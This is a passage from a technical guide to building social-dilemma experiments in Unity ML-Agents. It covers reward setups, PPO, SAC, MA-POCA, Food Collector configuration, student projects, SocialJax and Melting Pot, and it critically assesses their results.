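Upgrading can also change how long an experiment takes. In a reply to *ML-Agents 4.0.0 is now available!*, maryam_zia's announcement on Unity's forum, a user reported that agents on a Mac took five to seven times as long to make decisions as with an older version. The user had also changed the versions of Unity and PyTorch, the library that runs the networks, so ML-Agents may not have been the cause.

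### The training scenario that fits a social dilemma

Unity lists six training scenarios, which differ mainly in how the agents' rewards are related:

| Scenario | Rewards | Unity's example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-Agent | one agent's own | a single-player game |
| Simultaneous Single-Agent | independent | a dozen robot arms, each opening a door |
| Adversarial Self-Play | inverse | a two-player game |
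| Cooperative Multi-Agent | shared | a puzzle in which each agent has part of the information |
| Competitive Multi-Agent | inverse | team sports |
| Ecosystem | independent | a savanna with zebras, elephants and giraffes |

With inverse rewards, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a symmetric two-player game with such rewards, two players who make the same choice must each get 0. The payoff for mutual cooperation (R) therefore equals the payoff for mutual defection (P), so the game is not a social dilemma.

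With a shared reward, a lone cooperator and a lone defector get the same amount, so S equals T. R must be greater than S, and therefore greater than T, which rules out greed. The agents may still have trouble coordinating, but none can gain at another's expense.

The remaining scenarios have independent rewards. In one, robot arms train without affecting one another, and Unity describes this as a faster way of training one kind of character. In the other, called an Ecosystem, agents with their own rewards interact, as a social dilemma requires. A shared fishery fits here better than under inverse rewards, where Unity lists competition for a limited set of resources. The total catch depends on how much everyone takes, so one fisher's restraint can leave more for all.

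In ML-Agents, "Ecosystem" describes a reward setup in which each agent has its own reward. It has no dedicated setting or trainer, so the developer defines the rewards in the script and chooses one of the general algorithms. Food Collector, a ready-made example with five agents, has independent rewards. Such rewards don't guarantee a social dilemma, so the researcher still has to measure the payoffs of cooperating and defecting policies.

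By default, the ML-Agents trainer saves a copy of the policy network every 500,000 steps of experience, according to Unity's *Training Configuration File*. Researchers can use these copies to build a payoff table. The trainer deletes the oldest copies once it reaches a set number, but researchers can raise that limit to keep early policies for comparison with later ones.

### PPO and SAC

The toolkit's default algorithm is PPO, the policy-gradient method used in the SocialJax experiments. It learns from experience that the current policy has just collected. The alternative, soft actor-critic (SAC), stores experience in a replay buffer and reuses it. SAC often needs only a fifth to a tenth as many samples, but more network updates. Unity suggests it for slow simulations, where a step takes about a tenth of a second or more. SAC also encourages exploration by favouring policies that keep some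 randomness.

Unity recommends PPO when opponents keep changing, because old experience can be misleading. In the Stag Hunt example from the first section, the partner's rate of cooperation fell from 60% to 40%, which made the hare the better choice. If three quarters of the agent's stored experience comes from before the change, the partner appears to cooperate 55% of the time. Hunting the stag then seems to earn 2.2 and the hare 2.1, so an agent that learned from this experience would keep choosing the stag for too long.

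Unity gives this advice for competitive games, but the same problem arises whenever several agents learn at once. PPO reduces the problem by training on recent data, but does not eliminate it, because the partner's behavior can still change before the agent's next update.

### Help with rare rewards

Selfish agents sometimes fail in Clean Up because they never discover what cleaning does. ML-Agents has several tools for such cases:

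- Curiosity adds a reward for surprise. One network predicts the agent's next observation, in an encoded form, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse.
- Imitation learning starts from recorded demonstrations. In a task called Pyramids, six demonstration episodes cut the number of training steps to less than a quarter.
- Curriculum learning begins with an easy version of the task and makes it harder as the agent improves, as Willis and colleagues did for Clean Up.

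Some of these tools change what the experiment tests. An agent with a curiosity reward no longer maximises only the game's payoffs, and an agent trained on demonstrations of cleaning may clean because it is imitating them rather than because cleaning increases its payoff. A curriculum that teaches a lone agent how cleaning works is safer because it doesn't change the final game's incentives.

### Self-play

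In self-play, an agent trains against stored copies of earlier policies, its own or its opponent's. A copy stays fixed while the agent plays against it, so it is a steadier opponent than one that is learning at the same time. In one configuration for a soccer game with two strikers and a goalkeeper, the trainer stores a copy every 50,000 steps and keeps the latest ten. The agent faces the opponent's newest policy half the time and a stored copy otherwise.

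Training an agent against copies of itself doesn't change the incentive to defect. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent still gets a higher reward by defecting against a frozen cooperative copy of itself. LOLA also loses its mechanism when the partner is frozen, because it works by influencing how the partner learns.

Unity tracks progress in self-play with Elo ratings, a system that chess players use to compare their strength. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

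$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After the game, A's rating changes by K(s − E_A), where s is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K scales the adjustment. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Elo ratings suit soccer but not a game that both players can do well in. Suppose two agents with equal ratings play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the higher payoff counts as a win. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, but both pairs draw, so their ratings don't change. A defector that meets a cooperator wins 4 to 0, and with K = 16 its rating rises by 8 points while the cooperator's falls by 8. A population could therefore move from mutual cooperation to mutual defection while defectors held the highest ratings. Average payoffs for each pairing are more informative.

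### MA-POCA and the problem of credit

When a team shares one reward, an agent may be rewarded without having done anything useful, or go unrewarded despite playing well. MA-POCA (Multi-Agent Posthumous Credit Assignment) is Unity's method for working out how much each agent contributed. Cohen, Teng and colleagues developed it from an earlier method, COMA, in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

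Both methods use a central critic, a network that estimates the group's future reward from the observations of all its agents. The critic is needed only during training, because each agent's policy chooses actions from that agent's own observations.

To isolate one agent's contribution, the methods compare what happened with what would have happened on average if that agent had acted differently and the others had done the same. This average is the counterfactual baseline:

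$$b_i(s,\mathbf a) = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_i}\left[Q\left(s,(\mathbf a^{-i},a')\right)\right]$$

Here **a** is the list of all the agents' actions, **a**⁻ⁱ is the same list without agent i's action, and a′ is an action drawn from agent i's policy. Q is the discounted reward that the group can expect. The agent's advantage, which takes the place of Q(s, a) in the policy-gradient formula, is

$$A_i = Q(s,\mathbf a) - b_i(s,\mathbf a).$$

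A positive advantage makes the chosen action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

In Unity's Cooperative Push Block, all three agents must push a large block to earn the group a reward of 3. Suppose two agents are already pushing, and the third joins in with probability 0.6. Assume for simplicity that the group's expected reward is 3 if the third agent pushes and 0 if it stands idle. Averaging over these two choices gives a baseline of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so pushing has an advantage of 1.2 and standing idle has an advantage of −1.8. If the third agent instead stands idle while a teammate moves a small block worth 1, the group gets 1 whatever the third agent does, so the third agent's advantage is 0 and it gets no credit for its teammate's work.

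MA-POCA trains a separate network to estimate the baseline for agent j from its observation and the observations and actions of the other active agents. It then calculates the advantage as

$$A_j = y - \hat b_j ,$$

where b̂_j is the estimated baseline and y combines the rewards that the group went on to receive with the critic's estimates of what would follow.

### Learning from rewards after removal

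"Posthumous" in MA-POCA's name refers to agents that leave the game before their team succeeds. Suppose an agent gives up its place in the game, and its teammates earn a reward of 1 twenty steps later. If the agent's record ends when it leaves, its action appears to have earned nothing. MA-POCA includes the group's later rewards, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the action gets credit for about 0.82.

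When an agent is removed before an episode ends, other methods usually keep it in the data as a placeholder, called an absorbing state, until the end of the episode. The critic then has to learn to interpret the placeholders. Cohen and colleagues tested how hard this is by training networks on a simple task, averaging up to ten numbers. An ordinary network learned more slowly when the maximum number of placeholders was higher. A network with attention, a mechanism that can combine any number of inputs, needed no placeholders and learned faster. MA-POCA therefore uses attention over the agents that are still active, which also lets it handle agents that join partway through an episode.

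Cohen and colleagues compared MA-POCA with COMA and PPO in four cooperative games, using ten seeds for each method. In the two games with a fixed number of agents, MA-POCA learned slightly faster than COMA. The difference was much larger in the other two, where agents could appear or disappear, although COMA eventually found the best policy there too. PPO settled on a worse policy in all four games.

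The results support using MA-POCA for teams with a common reward. They show less about why PPO did worse, because it differed from MA-POCA in two ways: it had no central critic, and its agents couldn't learn from rewards given after they left. The researchers worked at Unity, designed three of the four games, and used their own version of COMA, without attention. None of the games gave agents conflicting interests, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for social dilemmas.

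### Self-sacrifice in Dungeon Escape

Dungeon Escape, one of the four games, looks like an example of altruism. In the version included with the toolkit, three agents are trapped with a dragon that holds the key to the door. An agent can kill the dragon by running into it, but this removes the agent from the game. A teammate can then pick up the key and open the door. According to Unity's *Example Learning Environments*, the only reward is 1, given to the whole group if any agent escapes.

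Cohen and colleagues used a harder version with five agents and two more dragons, which try to eat the agents. MA-POCA agents learned to make the sacrifice. PPO agents learned to use the key when they saw it, but not how to obtain it. They escaped about half the time, when one happened to bump into the right dragon. Their reward declined during training as they learned to avoid that dragon.

The MA-POCA agent that kills the dragon leaves the game but sacrifices no reward, because it learns from the same group reward as the survivors. To turn the three-agent version into a social dilemma, one could give an agent 1 if it escapes itself, 0.2 if it is still alive when the dragon leaves through its portal, and 0 if it dies. Assume that the survivors always escape once the dragon is dead and that, if several agents are willing to attack, each is equally likely to be the one that dies. Ignoring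 discounting, an agent's average reward is then:

| Other agents willing to attack | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward: willing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group reward: unwilling | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual reward: willing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Individual reward: unwilling | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

With the group reward, an agent willing to attack never earns less than an unwilling one. With individual rewards, it always earns less, even though three willing agents average 0.67 each and three unwilling ones get only 0.2. Willingness to attack is therefore altruistic only with individual rewards. The original game tests whether agents can learn that an action with a delayed benefit helps their team, and MA-POCA solves that learning problem.

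### Behavior names, teams and groups

Three settings determine how the agents in a scene are related, and they are easy to confuse:

| Setting | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Behavior name | which agents learn the same policy |
| Team ID | which agents are opponents in self-play |
| Group | which agents receive group rewards together |

In the two-against-two soccer game, all four players can have the same behavior name because they have the same abilities and aims. Each side has its own team ID and its own group. If a developer adds a second copy of the field to speed up training, the scene needs four groups but still only two team IDs.

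The behavior name is the most important setting for a social dilemma. Unity states that agents with the same behavior name learn the same policy, even if each receives its own reward. Copying a character in the Unity editor also copies its behavior name, so a researcher can train a shared policy by accident, which can change what the results mean. For independent learning, each agent needs a different name, and the researcher must list every name in the training configuration or provide default settings.

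In ML-Agents, all members of a group must have the same behavior name, so they always share a policy. A team with two kinds of character that have different actions therefore cannot form one group. Cohen and colleagues' method is more flexible, since it allows teammates to have different kinds of observations.

During training, Unity treats a group reward differently from equal individual rewards given to every member. It intends group rewards to make agents act in the group's interest. Developers can train groups with PPO or SAC, but the agents won't cooperate as well, and they won't learn from group rewards given after they leave the game.

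Unity's documentation is less clear about what happens when group members receive individual rewards under MA-POCA. The page on agents says that only the agent concerned receives such a reward, while the overview says that the team will work together to help that agent earn it. If the overview is right, group members are not selfish even when all their rewards are individual. The simplest way to keep agents selfish is to leave them out of groups and train them with PPO under separate names.

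### Using other algorithms

ML-Agents has no built-in trainer for LOLA, social influence or most of the other methods in the previous section. Some of these methods only change the reward, so a developer can add them in the game's script. For inequity aversion, the script would compare the agents' recent rewards and subtract the penalties. The script should also record the original payoffs separately, because the training reward no longer equals what each agent earned in the game.

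Methods that change the learning rule require work in Python. Since November 2022, developers have been able to add their own trainers through a plugin and use them alongside PPO, SAC and MA-POCA. They can also write the whole training program themselves and use Unity only to simulate the world. The second option is easier for LOLA, which requires access to both agents' networks.

Unity's *Python APIs* lists three ways to connect such a program. The interface modelled on Gym, a standard library for reinforcement learning, handles only one agent. The low-level interface gives the most control, but the PettingZoo wrapper is usually more convenient for several agents. It presents a Unity game in the format of PettingZoo, a common Python library for multi-agent environments, so a program written for that format can train agents in Unity with few changes.

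PettingZoo lets agents act either simultaneously or one after another. In the second case, the ML-Agents wrapper stores each action and advances the game only once every agent that needs to act has chosen, because sending data in batches is faster. Agents that appear to take turns in the Python program therefore still act at the same time in the game. If the order of moves is part of the dilemma, as when one player responds to another's gift, the game itself has to request decisions from the agents one at a time.

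A program that reads an agent's reward immediately after choosing its action may get an outdated value, because the game hasn't yet carried out the action. Unity recommends reading the reward with the wrapper's `last()` function when the agent's next turn begins.

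## How is a social-dilemma experiment built in Unity, and what have such studies found?

Food Collector, an example game in Unity's toolkit, already has most of the parts of a social-dilemma experiment. Five agents move around an arena with coloured spheres. As Unity describes it, an agent earns 1 for touching a green sphere and loses 1 for touching a red one, and it can fire a short laser that freezes another agent. Each agent gets its own reward, but all five have the same behavior name, so they learn one shared policy.

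Food Collector resembles Gathering, the apple game in which Leibo and colleagues studied scarcity and aggression. Its listed rewards include nothing for hitting a rival, so the only reason to fire is to get the food the rival would have eaten. But this resemblance doesn't make Food Collector a social dilemma. Its documentation describes agents that compete for food and gives no payoffs for cooperating and defecting. Unity's release notes, *ML-Agents Beta 0.3.0*, describe an early version with bananas, where competition or cooperation arises "based on available resources". Leibo and colleagues measured such an effect in Gathering. To study a social dilemma in Food Collector, a researcher would have to choose the settings carefully and then measure the payoffs.

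### Choosing regrowth and freeze times

It's easiest to start with two agents and no red spheres. Two agents are enough for a payoff table with R, S, T and P, and red spheres make the game harder to learn without affecting the conflict between the agents.

The main settings are how long a sphere takes to grow back and how long a hit freezes its target. A rough calculation shows how they interact. Let g be the number of spheres that grow per second, m the most that one agent can eat per second, a the time it takes to aim, and F the freeze time. Assume that two peaceful agents share the food equally, and that an attacker eats nothing while aiming. Attacking a peaceful rival then pays if

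$$F\,\min(g,\,m) > (a+F)\,\min(g/2,\,m).$$

The left side is what the attacker eats while its rival is frozen. The right side is what it would have eaten in the whole period without attacking. Suppose an agent can eat one sphere per second and needs two seconds to aim, and the arena has ten places where food grows:

| Regrowth delay | Spheres per second | Attacking pays if the freeze lasts |
|---|---|---|
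| 20 seconds | 0.5 | more than 2 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 1.25 | more than 3.3 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 2 | never pays |

With a five-second regrowth delay, there is enough food for both agents to eat as fast as they can, so an agent gains nothing by freezing its rival. A good first experiment would test every combination of 5- and 20-second delays with 1- and 10-second freezes. By this calculation, agents should learn to fire only when regrowth is slow and the freeze is long.

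The calculation covers only greed, the temptation to attack a peaceful rival. A dilemma also requires mutual peace to be better than mutual attack, and whether it is depends on when the regrowth timer starts. If the timer starts when an agent eats a sphere, uneaten food delays the next crop, so time agents spend aiming or frozen reduces the total harvest. If new food appears at a constant rate and accumulates, fighting may only change who gets it.

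Unity lists only the laser's length and the agents' size as adjustable properties of the standard game, so a researcher has to add both times to the C# scripts. BattleFoodCollector, an experimental variant also from Unity, has settings for freeze time and for a pause between shots, which could serve as a model. Researchers should keep the laser's length fixed while they vary the two times, because a longer laser probably makes aiming quicker.

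Making food grow back faster where more of it is left, as in Harvest, would instead turn the game into an overharvesting problem. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which documents a collection of multi-agent games, points out that an agent on its own has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of an episode. An experimenter can therefore train one agent alone as a check. If even that agent strips the arena, it hasn't learned how the food grows, and a collapse with several agents would be weak evidence of selfishness.

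### Separate learners and small rewards

To learn independently, the two agents need different behavior names, such as CollectorA and CollectorB, and should not belong to a group. The researcher can still speed up training by placing several copies of the arena in the scene, as Unity's *Making a New Learning Environment* describes. All copies of CollectorA then share one learned policy and all copies of CollectorB share another, so the two agents in each arena still learn separately.

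Giving agents separate behavior names also changes how much training each one gets. According to Unity, agents with the same behavior name count towards one shared limit on training steps. With a limit of 2 million, five agents with one name collect about 400,000 steps each, while five agents with separate names collect 2 million each. Researchers who compare shared and separate policies should allow for this, or they may mistake the effect of longer training for an effect of independence.

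Unity recommends keeping the total reward between one decision and the next within −1 to 1. A reward of 1 per sphere stays in that range only if the agent eats no more than one sphere between decisions. In Unity's tutorial, an agent decides once every ten steps, and a fast collector might eat two spheres in that time, for a total of 2. With a reward of 0.25 per sphere, an agent could eat up to four between decisions without exceeding the range.

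The same scaling works for the Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example, for instance if two agents play a round whenever they meet. Dividing its payoffs by 4 gives R = 0.75, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 0.25. Every payoff is then within the range, and all four conditions for a social dilemma still hold, because dividing all the payoffs by the same positive number does not change how they compare. However, the payoffs become smaller relative to any other reward in the experiment. A curiosity bonus that was negligible beside a payoff of 4 may matter beside a payoff of 1, so the researcher should either scale the bonus too or leave it out.

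A small penalty for firing can keep agents from shooting at random early in training, but it also makes aggression less profitable, and a large enough penalty removes the dilemma. Researchers who use one should include it in the game's payoffs and keep it the same in every condition.

### A configuration sketch

The configuration file sets the learning options for each behavior and can also hold values for the game itself, as Unity's *Training ML Agents* explains. The learning options below come from a file that Unity supplied for an earlier version of Food Collector:

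```yaml
behaviors:
  CollectorA: &settings
    trainer_type: ppo
    max_steps: 2000000
    keep_checkpoints: 5
    hyperparameters:
      batch_size: 1024
      buffer_size: 10240
      learning_rate: 0.0003
    network_settings:
      hidden_units: 256
      num_layers: 1
    reward_signals:
      extrinsic:
        gamma: 0.99
        strength: 1.0
  CollectorB: *settings

environment_parameters:
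  regrowth_delay: 20.0
  freeze_time: 10.0
```

The label `&settings` stores CollectorA's options, and `*settings` reuses them for CollectorB, so the two agents learn in the same way but have separate networks. The two names at the bottom are invented, and the game's scripts have to read them. "Extrinsic" is the toolkit's name for the reward that the game itself gives. This command starts one run:

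```
mlagents-learn dilemma.yaml --run-id=slow-long-1 --seed=1
```

The discount factor, gamma (γ), applies per decision, so changing how often agents decide can change how much they value the result of an attack, even if γ stays the same. An agent that decides five times a second makes 50 decisions during a ten-second freeze. At γ = 0.99, food at the end of the freeze is worth about 61% as much as food now. If the agent decides 50 times a second, the same food is 500 decisions away and worth less than 1% as much.

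### What the agents can know about one another

A policy can respond only to what the agent observes or remembers. In Food Collector, the main observation is a 40-by-40 grid around the agent's forward direction, which shows objects in six categories. The agent also observes its own velocity, whether it is frozen, and whether it has fired. The table shows what each observation makes possible and includes three more that a researcher could add.

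| Observation | What the agent's behaviour can depend on |
|---|---|
| Own velocity | how it is moving |
| Whether it is frozen | whether moving and firing will have any effect |
| Whether it has fired | its own attack |
| Grid of nearby objects | how much food is close by, and whether a rival is |
| Added: a separate category for each rival | which rival it has met |
| Added: memory | what a rival did earlier |
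| Added: each rival's recent harvest | which rival takes the most |

In the version of the game with camera images, Unity warns that training will not succeed unless agents get a signal telling them when they are frozen. One likely reason is that without it, an agent's actions sometimes work and sometimes do nothing, with no cause the agent can see.

The standard grid shows what kind of object is in a cell. If all rivals belong to the same category, an agent can't tell them apart. According to Unity, however, each cell can hold any information that fits into a single number. A researcher could give each rival its own category or record how much it has recently eaten.

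Unity's configuration for the earlier version has no memory module either, so an agent that has just thawed can't take into account who froze it, or that anyone did. With two agents, adding memory is enough for reciprocity, because each has only one rival. With five, an agent must also be able to recognise its rivals, or it might retaliate against the wrong one. If agents with neither ability fail to cooperate, the experiment hasn't tested whether reciprocity works.

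### From training runs to R, S, T and P

Before training, the researcher can control an agent from the keyboard, as Unity's tutorial recommends for any new game. In a social-dilemma game, the researcher can also play an attacker against a scripted partner to check that a hit freezes its target for the right time and to roughly estimate how long aiming takes.

During training, the toolkit's graphs show each behavior's total reward, but not how an agent earned it. The game's script should also record, for each agent and episode, the spheres eaten, shots fired, hits made and time spent frozen. The researcher can then measure aggression as in Gathering, by the number of shots per second while both agents are free to act.

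The payoffs then come from matches between trained policies, along the lines that Leibo and colleagues set out:

1. Train pairs of agents in all four combinations of regrowth delay and freeze time, with several seeds for each.
2. Sort the policies into peaceful and aggressive ones by firing rate, using limits chosen before looking at the payoffs.
3. Load the saved networks into a copy of the game where learning is switched off. Pair policies from different training runs, and swap the starting positions halfway through.
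4. Play every match under the same settings, for example the 20-second delay and ten-second freeze, whatever settings the policies trained under.
5. Average the food per episode for each pairing to get R, S, T and P, then check the four conditions.

The matches in step 3 should choose actions the same way training did, or their results can be misleading. ML-Agents can run a saved network either by drawing actions from the policy's probabilities or by always taking the most probable action. A policy that fires with a probability of 30% at each decision is quite aggressive, but it never fires if the game always takes the most probable action.

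If the researcher returns to five agents, a Schelling diagram replaces the table. The diagram needs ten averages from six kinds of group, ranging from five aggressive agents to five peaceful ones.

Computing time becomes a constraint as the number of runs grows. Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018), in *Unity*, measured 9.2 milliseconds per simulation step for Food Collector with four agents and camera images. At that speed, 2 million steps take about five hours, and ten seeds in each of four conditions take more than eight days, not counting the time to update the networks. Games without images can run faster, and several copies of the arena or of Unity can run in parallel.

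Repeated runs are still necessary. Juliani and colleagues trained Food Collector agents five times with each of the toolkit's two general algorithms. Final scores averaged 36.6 for PPO and 46.4 for SAC, each with a standard deviation of about 8. If the runs are independent, the difference between the averages is only about 1.9 times its standard error. The scores also don't show whether SAC agents found food more efficiently or fought less. Unity's benchmark score for the current version of the game is only 10, so scores from different versions can't be compared directly.

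### An undergraduate experiment on eliminating rivals

Few studies have examined social dilemmas in Unity, and the work closest to this design comes from students. In 2024, an undergraduate at Carleton University in Ottawa adapted Food Collector for an honours project to find out whether agents would take less if others could eliminate them. As in Harvest, food was more likely to appear where other food remained, and exhausted areas stayed empty. Depending on the condition, it took hits from one, two, three or four different agents to eliminate an agent permanently. The shooter and the target each lost 5 points per hit.

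The threat of elimination did not increase the group's reward. After 500,000 training steps, the total was highest, at about 12,000, when agents could not eliminate anyone. It was 11,500 when one attacker was enough and 9,000 when elimination took four. According to the student, agents eliminated others early to have fewer competitors. An agent that loses 5 points for a hit and then eats eight more spheres has a net gain of 3, whether or not the target was greedy. Agents also had no direct information about how much the others had eaten, and elimination could hardly deter greed if a modest agent was just as likely to be a target.

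However, the penalties make the totals hard to interpret. Each hit takes 10 points from the group, so an elimination removes at least 10 points with one attacker and 40 with four. Some of the decline may therefore come from the penalties rather than from agents harvesting less food. Separate counts of food and hits would have shown how much each contributed.

The student also compared algorithms in the condition that required three attackers. SAC scored about 11,800, PPO 10,500 and MA-POCA 10,200. But the score for three attackers in the first experiment was about 9,500. If that experiment used PPO, as most of the project did, two results for the same condition differed by 1,000 points, as much as many of the differences between conditions. The student's published summary gives only one figure per condition and doesn't state the number of runs, so the ranking of the algorithms is very uncertain.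 Permanent elimination also scored higher than a ten-second freeze (11,500 compared with 10,800), but that result is uncertain for the same reasons.

More basically, the student did not estimate a payoff table. The regrowth rule makes overharvesting possible, but it doesn't show that taking less food would have hurt an individual and helped the group. The project gives some reason to doubt that letting selfish agents punish one another will make them restrained, but it can't show how often punishment has this effect in social dilemmas.

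### Breaking walls and feeding a queen

*CSCI 566*, a course report by Guo, Leng and fellow students at the University of Southern California, studies how prosocial behaviour evolves. The students trained agents in two games with MA-POCA, Unity's algorithm for teams.

In the first, three agents started in a walled-off corner with ten food pellets that did not grow back. Another 30 pellets were outside the wall, and these reappeared elsewhere when an agent ate them. At least two agents had to touch the wall to break it. The agents took about a minute to break it at first and less than three seconds by the end of training. The total reward peaked at around 300 after about 1.8 million steps and then declined, which the students attribute to overfitting.

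The students also tested a curriculum in which a single agent could break the wall for the first million steps, and two were needed for the next million. Agents did better if the game required two from the start. The students suggest that agents trained on the curriculum had to unlearn breaking the wall without a partner. In the curriculum that Willis and colleagues used for Clean Up, by contrast, a lone agent learned a skill that was still useful in a group.

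The agents had little reason to act against one another. An agent earned 1 for each pellet it ate, and the whole group earned another 1. If the two rewards add up, the eater got 2 and each teammate got 1. Breaking the wall earned the group 10 and gave every agent access to more food. An agent might still have gained a little by eating inside while the other two opened the wall, but the report doesn't measure this incentive. The results are good evidence that the agents learned to coordinate, but little evidence of whether they would cooperate at their own expense. The students don't report how many runs they did for each version of the game.

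In the second game, agents collected carrots and could feed them to a "queen", which produced a new agent for every ten carrots. Agents died after two minutes, or after 20 seconds without food. The students did one training run of 2 million steps with camera images of 96 by 96 pixels and one with 128 by 128. The agents with sharper images collected food better and crashed into walls less often. Each image size had only one run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

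The students describe this as passing on genes, but the colony had no mutation, and in ML-Agents all members of a group share a policy. Each new agent therefore used the same network as the others, so selection had no inherited differences to act on. The agents also earned rewards for reproducing, 5 for the individual and 20 for the group, and the colony's growth shows that a shared policy learned to earn them.

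### Other work with Unity

Juliani and colleagues surveyed research that used Unity when version 1.0 of the toolkit was current. Their examples include indoor navigation, robot hands, curiosity and agents that assemble themselves into larger bodies, but no social-dilemma experiment. The closest is Arena, a set of multi-agent games and tools. According to Arena's *Tutorials*, developers can change the relations between agents during an episode, and its makers suggest studying populations in which agents die and others are born. These features would be useful for experiments on cooperation, but Arena provides no evidence about what agents learn in a social dilemma.

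Koliniati's *Exploring altruism*, a proposal from Goldsmiths, University of London, shows how a planned experiment can easily miss the dilemma. It describes a series of Unity experiments on stereotypes, reputation, bullying and the spread of strategies between neighbours, based on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the evolution of cooperation. It reports no training results. In its first case, two agents get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the cooperator gets −1. Each agent's payoff therefore depends only on what the other does, so neither gains anything by defecting.

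With these payoffs, T equals R and P equals S, so the game has neither greed nor fear. An agent gets 1 if its partner cooperates and −1 if its partner defects, whatever it does. In a single round, both choices earn a learner the same payoff, so any preference it develops comes from chance or from how its partner responds later. Raising the lone defector's payoff to 2 and lowering the lone cooperator's to −2 would turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

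## When is another simulator a better choice than Unity?

The student projects in Unity mostly lacked repeated runs, a measured payoff table and earlier results for comparison. Two research tools make these easier to get. SocialJax, the source of many of the training results and Schelling diagrams in earlier sections, trains agents very quickly. Melting Pot, from Google DeepMind, tests how trained agents behave with agents they didn't train with.

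| What a study may need | SocialJax | Melting Pot | Unity ML-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many training runs | thousands of game copies on one graphics processor | slow without many processors | slow, especially with camera images |
| Tested dilemmas | nine worlds with Schelling diagrams | several, among more than 50 worlds | none ready-made |
| Known baselines | results and code | results, but no code for the main agents | results for example games |
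| Unfamiliar partners | the researcher must train them | more than 250 test scenarios | the researcher must train them |
| Physics or vision | grid of numbers | images of a flat grid | 3D physics and cameras |

### Why SocialJax is fast

Usually a game runs on the main processor (CPU) while the policy network runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Observations and actions move between the two at every step, and each CPU core advances one copy of the game at a time. Guo, Shi and colleagues wrote SocialJax in JAX, a Google library that turns Python code into operations on large arrays, so the GPU can apply the rules of a grid world to thousands of copies at once. The agents also learn on that GPU, so their experience never has to leave it.

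The table gives steps per second for agents acting at random, on a machine with an Nvidia A100 (a data-centre GPU) and 14 CPU cores.

| World | Melting Pot, 1 copy | SocialJax, 1 copy | SocialJax, 4,096 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 4,500 | 2,200 | 2,700,000 |
| Coop Mining | 3,600 | 1,900 | 1,500,000 |
| Gift Refinement | 4,100 | 1,500 | 1,200,000 |
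| Mushrooms | 4,200 | 1,400 | 980,000 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, Closed and Partnership (each) | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |

SocialJax runs a single copy more slowly than Melting Pot does, so its advantage comes entirely from running copies in parallel. Melting Pot can also run copies in parallel, but it would need about 226, each at full speed, to match the last figure for Clean Up.

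Guo, Shi and colleagues also compared complete training runs. A billion steps of Coins took less than 3 hours in SocialJax. For Melting Pot, they extrapolated from measured speeds and estimated about 150 hours with the training library RLlib and 1,300 hours with another, Stable-Baselines3. The Melting Pot agents also had to process images instead of a grid of numbers. The comparison is between whole training setups, so only part of the difference comes from the simulator.

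The simulator may account for only a small part of training time. At 12,000 steps per second, one copy of the original Coins would finish a billion steps in 23 hours, so most of the 150 hours must have gone to other work, such as running and updating the networks. In SocialJax, simulating the game would take about five minutes of the three hours. Reported training times, where available, are therefore a better basis for planning experiments than simulator speed.

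### Testing agents among strangers

Agents that trained together can do much worse with new partners, as Lanctot and colleagues found in laser tag. Melting Pot makes new partners the test:

1. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, in a game world. They can use any method and as much training as they like.
2. They stop the learning and put some of these agents into a scenario. This is the same world, but bots that the agents have never met, the background population, take the remaining places.
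3. The score is the average reward of the focal agents. The bots' rewards don't count.

The focal agents outnumber the bots in "resident" scenarios and are outnumbered by them in "visitor" scenarios. A population has to cope with both. If each agent in Clean Up has learned to only clean or only eat, a scenario that happens to draw only eaters from the population will go badly.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the suite with about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* describes the current version. Its designers train the bots with special rewards for particular behaviours, then combine these behaviours with simple scripts. One bot in Clean Up cleans only if other players are cleaning, so if an agent surrounded by such bots waits for another player to start, none will.

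To compare worlds with different rewards, *Melting Pot 2.0* rescales each result so that the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. These scores can mislead when the worst agent does extremely badly, as agents that act at random do in Coins. If a random agent earned −200 and the best agent earned 20, an agent that earned nothing would score 200/220, or 0.91. The tested agents got high scores in Coins, though none had learned to cooperate. Anyone using these baselines should also look at the raw rewards.

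### What the Melting Pot contest found

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition held in 2023. Teams submitted agents for four worlds: Clean Up, a Prisoner's Dilemma arena, a berry-planting game and a contest over territory. In the final round, the organisers tested entries from 23 teams on 51 scenarios whose code and bots the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

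The winning team wrote rules by hand for each world instead of training agents. High-scoring entries often left the background bots with low rewards, and this was worst among the hand-written entries. In one recording, two focal agents removed the only bot and then shared the territory. That was a good strategy under the contest's scoring, which ignored what happened to the bots. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use more varied scenarios, rank entries separately in each world and measure the welfare of everyone involved.

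*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results by what each scenario demanded. It estimated how likely each entry was to have each of seven abilities, such as reciprocity and following conventions, along with a base rate of success where a scenario didn't demand an ability. Entries with high scores had high base rates, while some with lower scores were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The paper suggests that the top entries did well mainly where cooperation brought no advantage.

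The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The model predicts a score by multiplying seven factors, one for each ability, and uses the base rate for any ability a scenario doesn't require. Only a handful of scenarios require some of the abilities, so the base rate enters most predictions, and it will tend to be high for any entry with a high total. Still, both analyses give reason not to treat the contest score as a measure of cooperativeness.

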